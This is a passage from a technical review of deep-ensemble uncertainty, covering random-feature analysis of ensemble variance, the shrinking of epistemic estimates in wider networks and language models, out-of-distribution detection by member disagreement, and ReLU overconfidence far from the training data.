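where the sum runs over D features. Each ωᵢ is a list of random numbers that never changes, and training adjusts only the weights θᵢ. With φ(ω, x) = max(0, ω·x), known as ReLU, this is a neural network with one hidden layer of width D in which only the output layer learns. There are N training examples and D is larger than N, so the model is overparameterized. Of the weights that fit every label, gradient descent from θ = 0 finds those with the smallest sum of squares. All ensemble members share the training data and start from θ = 0, so they differ only in their random features.

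Write k(x, x′) for the average of φ(ω, x)φ(ω, x′) over all possible ω. This function, the kernel, measures how similarly random features respond to two inputs. As D grows, the randomness averages out and every network approaches the same prediction,

h∞(x) = k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y

where y lists the training labels, K holds the kernel between each pair of training inputs, and k(x) holds the kernel between x and each training input.

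To compare a finite network with this limit, split each feature's value at a new input into a weighted sum of its values at the training inputs and a remainder that is uncorrelated with them. Every member fits the training labels exactly, so the weighted sums contribute exactly h∞(x) to every member's prediction. Members can differ only through the remainders. If the remainders' contribution averages to zero, an infinite ensemble of finite networks predicts the same as one infinitely wide network, and

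variance of h(x) = E[(h(x) − h∞(x))²]

The ensemble variance is then the expected squared gap between a finite network and an infinitely wide one.

Dern and colleagues state as a theorem, under very weak assumptions, that the infinite ensemble equals the infinitely wide network. In simulations with six training examples, the average of 10,000 ReLU models was indistinguishable from the infinitely wide model. But the theorem is false as stated, and their proof that the remainders average to zero wrongly bounds a weighted average by an unweighted one.

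A small counterexample has one training example with label y and networks with two features. Each feature's values at the training input and the new input are equally likely to be (1, 2) or (2, −1). The products within these pairs, 2 and −2, average to zero, so the infinitely wide network predicts 0 at the new input. A finite network predicts 2y if both its features are (1, 2), −y/2 if both are (2, −1), and 0 if it has one of each. The average prediction of the finite networks is 0.375y.

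The error matters little for wide networks, so the capacity interpretation is still a good approximation. With 200 such features, the average prediction is about 0.0024y and the standard deviation is about 0.057y, so the variance and the squared gap differ by roughly 0.2%.

### When the spread is a posterior variance

Suppose a feature's values at any set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution. Uncorrelated Gaussian variables are independent, so the remainder at a new input has nothing to do with the feature's values at the training inputs. The equality between the two infinite models is then exact, and for D > N + 1 the variance is

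variance of h(x) = r²(x) · yᵀK⁻¹y / (D − N − 1)

with

r²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀK⁻¹k(x)

The factor r²(x) is the posterior variance of a Gaussian process with kernel k and noiseless labels. It equals the prior variance k(x, x) minus the reduction due to the training examples, which leaves 0 at a training input. The numerator yᵀK⁻¹y is the squared norm of h∞, which is large when labels differ sharply between similar inputs. Only r²(x) depends on the new input, so the ensemble variance ranks inputs in the same order as the posterior variance.

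With N = 6, the denominator is 193 for D = 200 and 1,993 for D = 2,000, so the wider networks have about a tenth of the ensemble variance on the same data. Doubling all the labels would quadruple the ensemble variance. Neither the width nor the scale of the labels affects the posterior variance.

If the true function is a draw from the Gaussian process, yᵀK⁻¹y averages N. The ensemble variance is then about 6/193, or 3%, of the posterior variance with 200 features, and 0.3% with 2,000. In this setting the posterior variance is also the expected squared error of h∞, which all members share. An engineer who used the spread to estimate the reducible error would therefore underestimate it by a factor of more than thirty with 200 features, and by even more with larger networks.

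The independence assumption fails for ReLU features. If the inputs have fewer dimensions than there are training examples, a feature's values at the training inputs can determine its ω, and therefore its value at every other input. The remainder is then uncorrelated with the training values but not independent of them, and the factor that multiplies r²(x) can vary from input to input.

Dern and colleagues show this with one feature and one training example. The feature's response at the training input has size 3 or 4, in suitable units, with equal probability. The remainder is nonzero at one new input only when that size is 3, and at another only when it is 4. Both new inputs have the same posterior variance, but the multipliers are 12.5/9 and 12.5/16, so the ensemble variance is 78% larger at the first. A weaker response at the training input requires a larger weight to fit the label, which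 magnifies the remainder.

In the simulations with ReLU features, N = 6 and D = 200, the ensemble variance and the posterior variance had visibly different shapes across the input range. The same was true with another activation function and with two-dimensional inputs. For these features, then, the spread does not match the posterior variance in size or reliably rank inputs in the same order, although it still measures the gap to a wider model.

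### Four small networks or one wide one

The Gaussian formula also implies that averaging several networks is much like training one wider network. With N = 6, averaging four networks of 200 features divides their variance by 4, so the denominator of the variance becomes 4 × 193 = 772. For one network of 800 features, it is 793. The average and the single wide network vary around the same h∞ by nearly the same amount. Dern and colleagues also bound the difference between two such predictors, but one term of the bound does not shrink as the networks grow, so comparing the variances is the better argument.

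Abe and colleagues had already found this similarity in trained image classifiers. They compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with a single WideResNet-18-4, which is four times as wide. Both had a Brier score of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR10.1, a newer test set collected by the same procedure. For each image, the researchers then calculated how much the ensemble and the wide network each improved on the score of a single ResNet-18.

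The two improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR10.1. Because the ensemble's variance equals its average gain in Brier score over its members, Abe and colleagues concluded that the variance estimates how much a larger network would improve the prediction.

Part of this correlation is automatic, because both improvements are measured against the same ResNet-18. If that network does unusually badly on an image, both alternatives look better by comparison. Even if the three models' scores varied independently by equal amounts, the two improvements would have a correlation of 0.5. The controls are more informative, because they show that the wide network's gains resembled the ensemble's about as closely as would be expected from a second ensemble with the same performance. So ensembling and widening fix largely the same errors, but the correlation overstates how well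 an ensemble's variance can predict the gain on a particular image.

### Noise in the starting function and in the kernel

An ordinary network does not start from zero outputs as the random-feature model does. Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald (2022), in *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*, analyse what this adds to the variance. When a very wide network trains on squared error, its final prediction is close to

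f(x) = f₀(x) + Q(x)(y − f₀(X))

Here f₀ is the function the untrained network computes, and y − f₀(X) is the vector of its errors on the training inputs X. The weights Q(x) determine how much correcting each error moves the prediction at x. They come from the neural tangent kernel, which measures how strongly a training step on one input changes the output at another. The seed affects both f₀ and Q.

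Kobayashi and colleagues split the variance across seeds into three main parts, plus smaller correction terms. Va comes from the starting function, with the kernel held at its average. Vc comes from the kernel alone, as if every network's starting function were zero. Vi comes from the interaction of the two. Vc and Vi shrink in proportion to 1/width, but Va approaches a limit that is generally positive.

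The two-weight linear model has only Va because its Q is fixed. Its predictions differed because it started from (3, 1) or (0, 4). The random-feature model has only Vc, so its variance vanishes as D grows. The capacity interpretation therefore explains only part of an ordinary ensemble's variance, because networks with different starting functions still disagree at infinite width.

Does the surviving part have a Bayesian interpretation? Let K be the covariance of the starting function across seeds. In the limit of infinite width,

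Va = K(x, x) + Q K(X, X) Qᵀ − 2Q K(X, x)

This expression is smallest when Q = K(x, X)K(X, X)⁻¹, and it then equals the posterior variance of a Gaussian process with covariance K. An infinitely wide network has this Q if only its output layer is trained. When all layers are trained, Q comes from a different kernel, and Va is generally larger than the posterior variance. Some modified training procedures make the two variances equal.

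Kobayashi and colleagues tested how much the two kinds of noise matter in practice by removing one at a time. They isolated the kernel noise by subtracting each network's untrained output from its trained output. They isolated the noise in the starting function by giving all members the same starting weights and replacing their common starting function with the outputs of different untrained networks. They then used the variance to distinguish unfamiliar images from familiar ones, and scored it by AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar image has a higher variance than a random familiar one.

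For five small networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), the AUROC on pictures of clothing was 0.974 for the ordinary ensemble, 0.924 with kernel noise alone and 0.988 with starting-function noise alone. For convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, starting-function noise alone did worse than guessing on house numbers, at 0.455, while the other two versions scored about 0.555. With a much larger WideResNet trained with cross-entropy, the three versions scored within 0.01 of one another on all five unfamiliar datasets. The source of the noise can matter, but the WideResNet result gives little reason to expect a large effect in realistic classifiers.

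### Estimates that shrink as networks grow

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, expected epistemic uncertainty to rise with the number of parameters, because a larger model can fit the same data in more ways. They trained ensembles of ten networks, each with two hidden layers, for many combinations of width and training-set size. On MNIST, mutual information fell as the training set grew, as they expected, but it also fell as the networks became wider.

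On CIFAR-10, Fellaji and Pennerath found low mutual information where they had expected a peak, in large networks with little data. They call this region the epistemic uncertainty hole. Ten ResNet-18 networks had the same problem. With fewer than about a thousand training images, their mutual information rose as images were added. The hole also affected the detection of unfamiliar inputs. Large networks trained on few CIFAR-10 images had higher mutual information on CIFAR-10 images than on house numbers, so the AUROC fell below 0.5. The same happened in small networks with a lot of data, which Fellaji and Pennerath could not explain.

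Fellaji and Pennerath did not establish what causes the hole, but the Gaussian formula suggests one possibility. With no training data, every random-feature network predicts zero, so the ensemble variance is zero. Adding examples lowers the posterior variance r²(x) but raises yᵀK⁻¹y, which averages N, the number of examples. Suppose D = 2,000 and the posterior variance at some input falls from 0.95 with 10 examples to 0.80 with 100. The ensemble variance then rises from about 0.005 to 0.042. Short training may also cause the hole. Fellaji and Pennerath trained for a fixed number of passes through the data, so at a given batch size, networks with a tenth of the images received a tenth of the updates and may have stayed closer to their uncertain starting predictions.

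In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2024) repeated the MNIST experiment with networks up to 128 times as wide as the narrowest. The table gives the average mutual information on digits and on pictures of clothing, and the AUROC for using it to tell the two apart.

| Relative width | Accuracy on digits | Mutual information, digits | Mutual information, clothing | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
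| 1 | 98.0% | 0.0397 | 0.228 | 0.824 |
| 8 | 98.5% | 0.0182 | 0.162 | 0.842 |
| 32 | 98.7% | 0.0110 | 0.110 | 0.847 |
| 128 | 98.5% | 0.0096 | 0.110 | 0.848 |

The estimates fell by factors of about four and two, while accuracy hardly changed. Detection still improved slightly, because it depends on how the estimates rank the inputs rather than on their size. However, if a fixed threshold was chosen for the narrow networks, far fewer pictures of clothing exceed it with the wide ones.

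Kirsch argues that a wide network acts as an implicit ensemble by averaging over many internal parts. An ensemble of wide networks then behaves like an ensemble of ensembles, and the averages of the inner ensembles disagree less as each gains members. To demonstrate this with explicit ensembles, Kirsch divided 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into equal groups and measured the mutual information between the groups' averaged predictions. It fell as the groups grew from one network to twelve. Part of this fall must come from having fewer groups, since mutual information comes out too low in small ensembles and groups of twelve left only two averages to compare.

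Kirsch also extracted ten smaller networks from a single wide MNIST network by learning which weights to keep in each. Their mutual information was close to that of ten separately trained wide networks. But the training objective favored using different weights in each smaller network as well as fitting the training data, so it may have created some of the disagreement. Kirsch acknowledges that the result does not establish that implicit ensembling caused the fall.

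Kobayashi and colleagues show that noise from the networks' starting functions survives even at infinite width. Kirsch's claim that infinitely wide networks all converge to the same predictor, and that their disagreement vanishes completely, therefore holds only without that noise. The MNIST results fit the analysis by Kobayashi and colleagues better, since the mutual information on clothing images stayed at 0.110 between relative widths of 32 and 128.

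Low estimates also have causes other than network size. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports even smaller epistemic estimates in graph neural networks of standard size. These networks combine information from neighbouring points, and this smoothing limits how far ensemble members can disagree. When the inputs shifted and errors grew, the ensembles still improved the log-likelihood by less than 3%.

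### Language models

In the largest recent test, *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) compared models from several public families, including Pythia, DataDecide and Qwen, on web text from August 2026. They measured spread as the amount by which averaging the members' log-probabilities lowers the cross-entropy, and called this the visible part of the epistemic loss. The invisible part is the loss above the irreducible minimum that remains after averaging, including the errors that the members share.

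Both parts of the reducible loss, the visible spread and the invisible part, fell roughly as powers of the number of parameters. For DataDecide models trained on the web dataset C4, which differ only in their seeds, the exponents were 0.162 for the spread and 0.240 for the invisible part. Ten times as many parameters would therefore reduce the spread by about 31% and the invisible part by about 42%. The spread fell more slowly in every family, so it made up a larger share of the reducible loss in larger models. The invisible part depends on an uncertain estimate of the irreducible loss, but a check against a reference model's predictions gave similar trends.

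In the random-feature example, the spread instead fell from 3% to 0.3% of the shared error. That error came from having only six training examples, so adding features did not reduce it. Language models, by contrast, do not normally fit every training token exactly, and a larger one can learn patterns that a smaller one misses. Whether the spread covers more or less of the error in a larger network therefore depends on whether the error is limited by data or by capacity.

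Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also trained small models to predict text one character at a time, using different amounts of training data. Beyond 25 bytes of text per parameter, the spread changed little. This is hard to reconcile with a Bayesian reading of the spread, because a posterior's mutual information should halve each time the data doubles, according to Jain and Bates's large-sample formula.

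*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why agreement can be uninformative in models that learn from examples in their input. When the training objective has a single best predictor, well-trained members all converge to it, even if that predictor averages over several possibilities. Suppose each member trains on tosses of many coins, whose chances of heads range evenly from 0 to 1, and then sees one toss of a new coin, which lands heads. Every well-trained member gives the best prediction for the next toss, a 2/3 chance of heads, so the spread is zero even though the coin's true chance of heads still has a posterior variance of 1/18.

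## Detecting out-of-distribution inputs by disagreement

Many engineers use ensemble spread to detect out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a source other than the one that produced the training data. All members fit the same training examples, so they make similar predictions near those examples. Elsewhere the training data doesn't constrain their predictions, so members trained with different seeds should disagree. A large spread would then mark an input as unfamiliar.

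The three versions of the model with two weights disagree at (1, 0), which correctly marks that input as new, but they agree at (2, 2), which is just as new. The spread depends on whether the training examples determine the prediction, which they can do even at inputs they don't include. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) points out, for networks that stand in for engineering simulations, that disagreement involves no explicit comparison with the training inputs. One therefore has to check whether members respond differently to unfamiliar inputs.

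### Scoring a detector

A detector computes a score for each input and rejects the input as unfamiliar if the score exceeds a threshold. People usually set the threshold using only familiar data, often so that the detector accepts 95% of it. FPR@95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts at this threshold, so lower is better. The name is short for the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, with familiar inputs as the positives. AUROC measures how well the scores rank unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones, without using a particular threshold, and guessing gives 0.5.

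A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss many unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the scores of familiar inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of unfamiliar inputs follow the same distribution shifted to a mean of 2. The AUROC is 0.92, but a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs also accepts 36% of unfamiliar ones. If 100 out of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, the detector catches 64 of them and also rejects 495 familiar ones.

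Results also depend on the kind of shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes covariate shifts, which change how inputs look but not what their labels are, from semantic shifts, which bring in new classes. For a classifier of cats and dogs, photographs of cats and dogs from another camera are a covariate shift, and a picture of an airplane is a semantic shift. Researchers call new classes "near" if they resemble the training classes and "far" if they don't. Under a covariate shift, a correct answer still exists, so a user may prefer a good prediction to a rejection.

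### Spread at equal uncertainty

The early evidence was encouraging. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested ensembles on classes absent from their training data: letters after training on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10's objects after training on house numbers, and ImageNet's other categories after training on its dogs. The entropy of the averaged prediction was higher for the unfamiliar classes, and it grew with the number of members. Adding members does not change the average of their individual entropies in expectation, so the growth must come from disagreement.

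However, they did not test whether disagreement separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs better than the members' own entropy does. They reported disagreement only through example images. The members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1.

Abe and colleagues tested in 2022 whether disagreement adds information beyond the members' own uncertainty. They used ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet, each with five members, and compared familiar test images with shifted images of the same classes. The shifted sets included CINIC10, which fills CIFAR-10's classes with shrunken ImageNet photographs, and ImageNetV2, a new test set collected in the same way as ImageNet. The variance of the members' probabilities tended to be higher on the shifted images, which is consistent with the argument for using disagreement to detect them.

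They then compared images at the same average member uncertainty, measured by U = 1 − Σ pₖ². Images with the same average can still differ in variance. With two classes, two members that both give class A a probability of 0.9 have an average uncertainty of 0.18 and no variance, while two members that give it 0.9 and 0.1 have the same average uncertainty but a variance of 0.32. If a lack of training data made members disagree more, shifted images should have had more variance than unshifted ones at every level of average uncertainty.

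The variance at each level was nearly the same on familiar and shifted images. In the main examples, the two curves differed by about 1%, and many of the differences were no larger than when the researchers randomly shuffled images between the two sets. There were exceptions among artificially corrupted images, such as heavy noise with one architecture, but they followed no consistent pattern across networks and datasets.

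The average variance can be higher on shifted images than on familiar ones even if the variance at each level of confidence is the same. Suppose the variance is 0.02 for images on which the members are confident and 0.10 for images on which they are unsure, whether the images are familiar or shifted. If the members are unsure about 10% of the familiar images and 40% of the shifted ones, the average variance rises from 0.028 to 0.052. It nearly doubles only because the members are individually unsure more often, which can be measured without comparing them.

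For contrast, Abe and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process to 25 points between 0 and 5, with a noise variance of sin²(x) + 0.01, and examined its predictions between −5 and 5. The noise variance is symmetric around zero, so the same levels occur on both sides. At equal noise, the posterior variance was much larger on the side without data. They concluded that one should not interpret ensemble members as true posterior samples.

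The comparison is only suggestive, though that conclusion may well be right. The Gaussian process had no data on one side, while CINIC10 contains photographs of the same kinds of objects as CIFAR-10. An exact posterior over image classifiers might not be much wider on those photographs either.

### New classes

All the shifts in that experiment kept the same classes. Xia and Bouganis (2022) tested new classes in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They trained five ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, and tested them on nine sets of unfamiliar images, ranging from similar ImageNet classes to photographs of textures, medical images and random noise.

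| Score | Mean AUROC | Mean FPR@95 | FPR@95 on similar classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, one network | 0.860 | 62.1% | 82.3% |
| Energy, one network | 0.886 | 47.7% | 82.6% |
| Mutual information, five networks | 0.835 | 78.8% | 84.2% |
| Entropy of the averaged prediction | 0.882 | 58.0% | 80.9% |
| Average of the members' entropies | 0.881 | 57.5% | 80.4% |
| Average of the members' energies | 0.902 | 43.4% | 80.5% |

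Mutual information did worse than the entropy of a single network. On iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals, it missed 90% of the images, compared with 59% for single-network entropy. Adding mutual information to the members' average entropy, which gives the entropy of their averaged prediction, made little difference on average. On new classes that resembled the training classes, no score in the table detected more than a fifth of the images.

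The energy score is

−log Σ exp(vₖ)

where the logits vₖ are the network's raw outputs, before it converts them into probabilities. The conversion discards the overall level of the logits. For example, logits of (10, 8) and (2, 0) both give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and therefore the same entropy, but their energies are −10.1 and −2.1. A higher energy counts as a sign of unfamiliarity. One network scored by energy beat five networks scored by entropy, so in this experiment the choice of score mattered more than the size of the ensemble.

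Xia and Bouganis attribute the poor showing of mutual information to the members' own entropy, which already rises on unfamiliar images. (Their text at one point has it falling, evidently a slip.) Members that are unsure cannot disagree much, because strong disagreement requires confident members. With K classes, the entropy of the averaged prediction is at most log K, so

mutual information ≤ log K − average entropy

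If every member spreads its probability evenly over all 200 classes, the mutual information is zero.

The mutual information of a five-member ensemble can never exceed log 5, or 1.61 nats. Average entropy lowers that limit only when it exceeds 3.69 nats, the entropy of an even spread over 40 classes. Below that point, unsure members could still disagree strongly by favouring different classes. In the experiment, however, mutual information was low on unfamiliar images with high average entropy, presumably because the members had learned from the same labels and so tended to favour the same classes.

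At a given average entropy, mutual information was about the same on familiar and unfamiliar images, which extends the finding of Abe and colleagues to new classes. On the textures, however, it was slightly higher at equal average entropy, and adding it to average entropy improved detection.

The clearer exception was ImageNet-O, where mutual information was the best of the uncertainty scores. ImageNet-O consists of images of new classes on which a trained ResNet made confident predictions. Xia and Bouganis suggest that the ensemble members are individually more confident on such images, which leaves more room for disagreement between them. That seems plausible, since images chosen because one network was confident may not lead other networks to the same answer. Disagreement may therefore be most useful for unfamiliar inputs on which a single network would be confident.

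### Averaging detectors

Ensembles improved detection in this experiment, but not through mutual information. Xia and Bouganis explain the improvement by treating each member as a separate detector with its own mistakes. Suppose the threshold is 1 and an unfamiliar image has entropies of 0.2, 1.8, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 under the five members. The first network alone would accept the image, but the average entropy is 1.6, so the ensemble rejects it. Differences between members still matter on this account, because averaging would not help if they all made the same mistakes.

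A short proof supports averaging the ensemble members' scores. If a linear rule turns each score into a probability that the input is unfamiliar, the logarithmic loss of the averaged probability is never higher than the members' average loss. The proof does not guarantee a lower FPR@95, but averaging did lower it from 47.7% to 43.4% for the energy score.

In *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2023) measured how much detection performance varies between separately trained networks. They trained five DenseNet121 networks on ImageNet from different seeds, all with accuracies between 74.2% and 74.5%. On iNaturalist images, the FPR@95 of RankFeat, a detector that removes the dominant component of a network's internal features before scoring, ranged from 47% to 85%. The FPR@95 of the energy score varied less, from 53% to 61%. RankFeat was far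 worse than energy on one network and clearly better on another, so a comparison based on one seed could have favoured either method.

Averaging the features or logits of four networks lowered RankFeat's mean FPR@95 on iNaturalist from 63% to 41%, below that of the best single network. The standard deviation fell from 14 to 5 percentage points. Some of this drop is expected, because any two groups of four drawn from five networks share at least three members. For the energy score, the mean FPR@95 fell from 55% to 49%.

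An alternative to an ensemble is one larger network. Fang and colleagues compared three DenseNet121 networks with one ResNet-50 that has slightly more parameters than the three together. The three averaged networks did better with most detectors, including energy (50% against 57% on iNaturalist), but the ResNet-50 generally did better with a detector based on the size of gradients. The architectures also differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ensembling. Abe and colleagues measured accuracy on shifted images of the same classes and found that ensembles did no better than one would predict for a single network with the same accuracy on familiar images.

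Detection performance varies with training method as well as random seed. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) evaluated 21 detection methods on 56 ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways. Average detection performance rose and then fell as accuracy on familiar images increased, and the results depended strongly on which training method was paired with which detector. A more accurate ensemble is therefore not necessarily a better detector.

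### Recent benchmarks

The results from 2022 and 2023 weakened the case for disagreement as a detection score, but researchers still use it, and it sometimes works well. Toure and Stephens trained a five-member ensemble on intensive care records and tested whether it could recognize newborns' records as out-of-distribution. Mutual information had an AUROC of 0.752 and variance 0.750, compared with 0.701 for the ensemble's confidence in its most probable class. They trained only one ensemble, so the size of this advantage is uncertain. Disagreement may have worked better because clinical outcomes are hard to predict even for familiar patients, which makes low confidence a poor sign of novelty.

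*Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) reports that the average mutual information of a deep ensemble trained on CIFAR-100 was 3.2 times as high on CIFAR-10 images as on familiar ones. But a ratio of averages can mislead because it ignores how much the scores vary within each group. In the hospital experiment, variance had a higher ratio than mutual information (2.72 against 2.32) but a slightly lower AUROC.

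Deep ensembles also remain hard to outperform as a complete method. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026), a deep ensemble separated CIFAR-10 images from house numbers better than a single network or two kinds of ensemble that use fewer computing resources. But Gillis and Trappenberg rate some single networks that measure distance from the training data as top-tier detectors, with much less computation. Training ensemble members from independent seeds also may not produce the most useful disagreement. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) tested one network with several outputs, trained to disagree, on satellite images. When scored by mutual information, it matched or outperformed five separate networks in most comparisons.

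Applied papers have come to make more modest claims for disagreement. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) uses the mutual information of five networks as its main score for deciding when to withhold an automatic decision, but calls this score a proxy for epistemic uncertainty. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning, includes ensemble variance among its detectors but warns against treating it as a comprehensive anomaly score.

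Some poor detection results come from errors in the benchmark. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) examined a benchmark whose "unfamiliar" set contained one of the training classes. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911.

### Uncertain labels and unfamiliar inputs

Li and colleagues argue that better scores and cleaner benchmarks cannot fix detection based on a classifier's uncertainty, because that uncertainty is about which known label applies, not whether the input comes from another distribution. A classifier of cats and dogs can be confident about a picture of an airplane if the picture contains features that separate cats from dogs.

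Scores based on label uncertainty can flag familiar images and miss unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so a network should be uncertain about their single label even though the photographs are familiar. When Li and colleagues used these scores to distinguish such photographs from images of new classes, the AUROC was only about 0.6. Networks were also as confident on pictures of striped textures as on familiar images. Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet, the scores missed more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average at the usual threshold.

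Mutual information should avoid the first kind of error, since it is zero when all members give the same probabilities. In practice it helps less, because Mucsányi and colleagues found that mutual information and average entropy rank ImageNet's images in much the same order. No measure of disagreement can detect the striped textures if the members are all confident in the same answer.

Ensemble members can easily make the same mistake, since training on the same labels rewards the same features. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Its internal features for dogs and cats overlapped heavily because it had never needed to tell them apart, and a detector based on distance between features had an AUROC of 0.537. The members of an ensemble trained on the same three classes would probably all classify the dogs as cats.

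To find out how much information the features contain, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, although real detectors have no access to the unfamiliar ones. Even with the largest network, pretrained on a very large collection of images, this classifier fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC on difficult new classes. *MOOD* (2026) found that a comparable classifier did no better than guessing in three of five tasks that involved predicting properties of materials, so a better score computed from the same features would have made little difference there.

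Li and colleagues also object to using epistemic uncertainty as the measure of unfamiliarity. They argue that with unlimited familiar data, the posterior narrows to a single model and epistemic uncertainty disappears, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. They illustrate this with an approximate posterior over the last layer of a network that classifies airplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, the posterior narrowed and detection got worse.

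The objection holds only if familiar data eventually determine every prediction. In the model with two weights, exact examples with inputs such as (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) would determine the sum of the weights but not their difference, so a posterior would stay wide at (1, 0) no matter how many such examples were added. The last-layer experiment is closer to the opposite case, since plentiful data leave few directions undetermined in a linear layer on fixed features. Li and colleagues are right that perfect epistemic uncertainty is not the same as unfamiliarity, but their experiment does not establish that every ensemble becomes a worse detector as its training set grows.

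A more basic difficulty affects every detector trained only on familiar data. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and unfamiliar ones follow the same distribution with mean 2. The best score is the input itself, with an AUROC of 0.92. A detector that uses the exact familiar distribution and rejects improbable inputs has an AUROC of only 0.86, because it also rejects inputs far below zero, nearly all of which are familiar. If the unfamiliar inputs had a mean of −2 instead, the best score would be the negative of the input. The best score therefore cannot be determined from familiar data alone, or from disagreement between networks trained on that data.

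A user may also care more about whether a prediction is wrong than about where the input came from. Bernardino and Aparicio (2026), in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, simulated ensembles whose members scatter up to six times as widely on shifted cases as on ordinary ones, which matches the assumption behind using spread to detect shift. Reviewers could check 10% of the cases. The share of the ensemble's errors they found was 13 to 65 percentage points lower when cases were chosen by disagreement alone than when they were chosen by the entropy of the averaged prediction, which already includes the disagreement.

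Adding members increased the shortfall. With the largest difference in scatter, it grew from 13 points with three members to 57 with fifty, even though more members make shifted cases easier to recognize. This happened roughly because averaging cancels the members' individual scatter. With three members, the average logit had a variance around its class mean of 1.33 on shifted cases and 0.28 on ordinary ones. With fifty, the variances were 0.31 and 0.25, so the shifted cases were hardly more error-prone than the ordinary ones.

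*When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) found that, for classifiers trained on noisy labels, low-confidence mistakes on familiar images received much the same scores as unfamiliar images. One response is to use separate tools to detect errors and unfamiliar inputs. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026), a novelty detector flags unfamiliar recordings of brain activity, while the classifier's own confidence indicates which predictions on familiar recordings are unreliable. The combination gave higher accuracy on the accepted recordings than either method alone, both on familiar data and on a mix of familiar and unfamiliar data.

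## Confident agreement far from the training data

Many classifiers become more certain the further an input lies from the training data. When all members of an ensemble are certain of the same class, their probabilities hardly differ, so the ensemble's variance can be low even far from that data.

### Why distance makes a classifier certain

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this for networks of ReLU units in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A ReLU unit outputs max(0, z), so it is either off or passes z on unchanged. As long as no unit switches on or off, the whole network is an affine function, so each logit changes at a constant rate as the input moves along a straight line. The possible on-off patterns divide the input space into a finite number of regions, each with its own affine function.

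Now multiply an input x by a growing number a, so that it moves along a ray away from the origin. The regions are convex, so the ray cannot return to a region after leaving it. Since there are finitely many regions, it must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From there on, the logit of class k is

vₖ(ax) = sₖa + cₖ

where the slope sₖ and the constant cₖ no longer change. Softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities, gives class k a probability of exp(vₖ)/Σ exp(vⱼ). The class with the largest slope gains on every other class in proportion to a, so its probability tends to 1.

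With two classes, only the difference between the logits matters. Suppose a small network has one input x and the logit difference

v(x) = max(0, x) − ½ max(0, x − 2)

Beyond x = 2, no unit switches on or off, and v(x) = x/2 + 1. The probability of the favoured class is 0.9975 at x = 10 and 0.99998 at x = 20, even if no training example had an x above 3. When x is negative, both units are off and the network gives each class 50%, however far away the input is. The theorem excludes such cases by requiring that no two logits have identical weights in any region. Hein and colleagues consider violations very unlikely in a normally trained network. The theorem also excludes the rare directions in which two classes tie for the largest slope.

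A common correction for overconfidence is to divide all logits by a constant. The network still becomes certain far from the training data, but dividing by 2 means that the input must go roughly twice as far to reach the same confidence. The architecture matters more. Hein and colleagues also prove that if a network's units respond only to inputs near particular training points, every unit's output falls to zero far away, so all classes get nearly equal probabilities.

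### From one network to an ensemble

The theorem applies to each ensemble member separately. Suppose three members classify inputs as A or B, and at distance a along some ray their logit differences in favour of A are 0.8a, 1.0a and 1.2a. The table compares this ensemble with one whose first slope is −0.8.

| Slopes | Distance a | Probabilities of A | Variance of the probabilities | Standard deviation of the logits |
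|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 | 1 | 0.690, 0.731, 0.769 | 0.0010 | 0.16 |
| 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 | 10 | 0.9997, 0.99995, 0.99999 | 0.00000002 | 1.6 |
| −0.8, 1.0, 1.2 | 1 | 0.310, 0.731, 0.769 | 0.043 | 0.90 |
| −0.8, 1.0, 1.2 | 10 | 0.0003, 0.99995, 0.99999 | 0.222 | 9.0 |

When all slopes are positive, the variance of the probabilities peaks at about 0.0013 near a = 1.6 and then falls towards 0, although the logits keep moving apart. With one negative slope, the variance approaches 2/9, the maximum for three members. In both ensembles, every member's probability approaches 0 or 1, so the limit of the mutual information depends only on how many members predict each class. It tends to 0 nats if all three predict the same class and to 0.637 nats if one differs.

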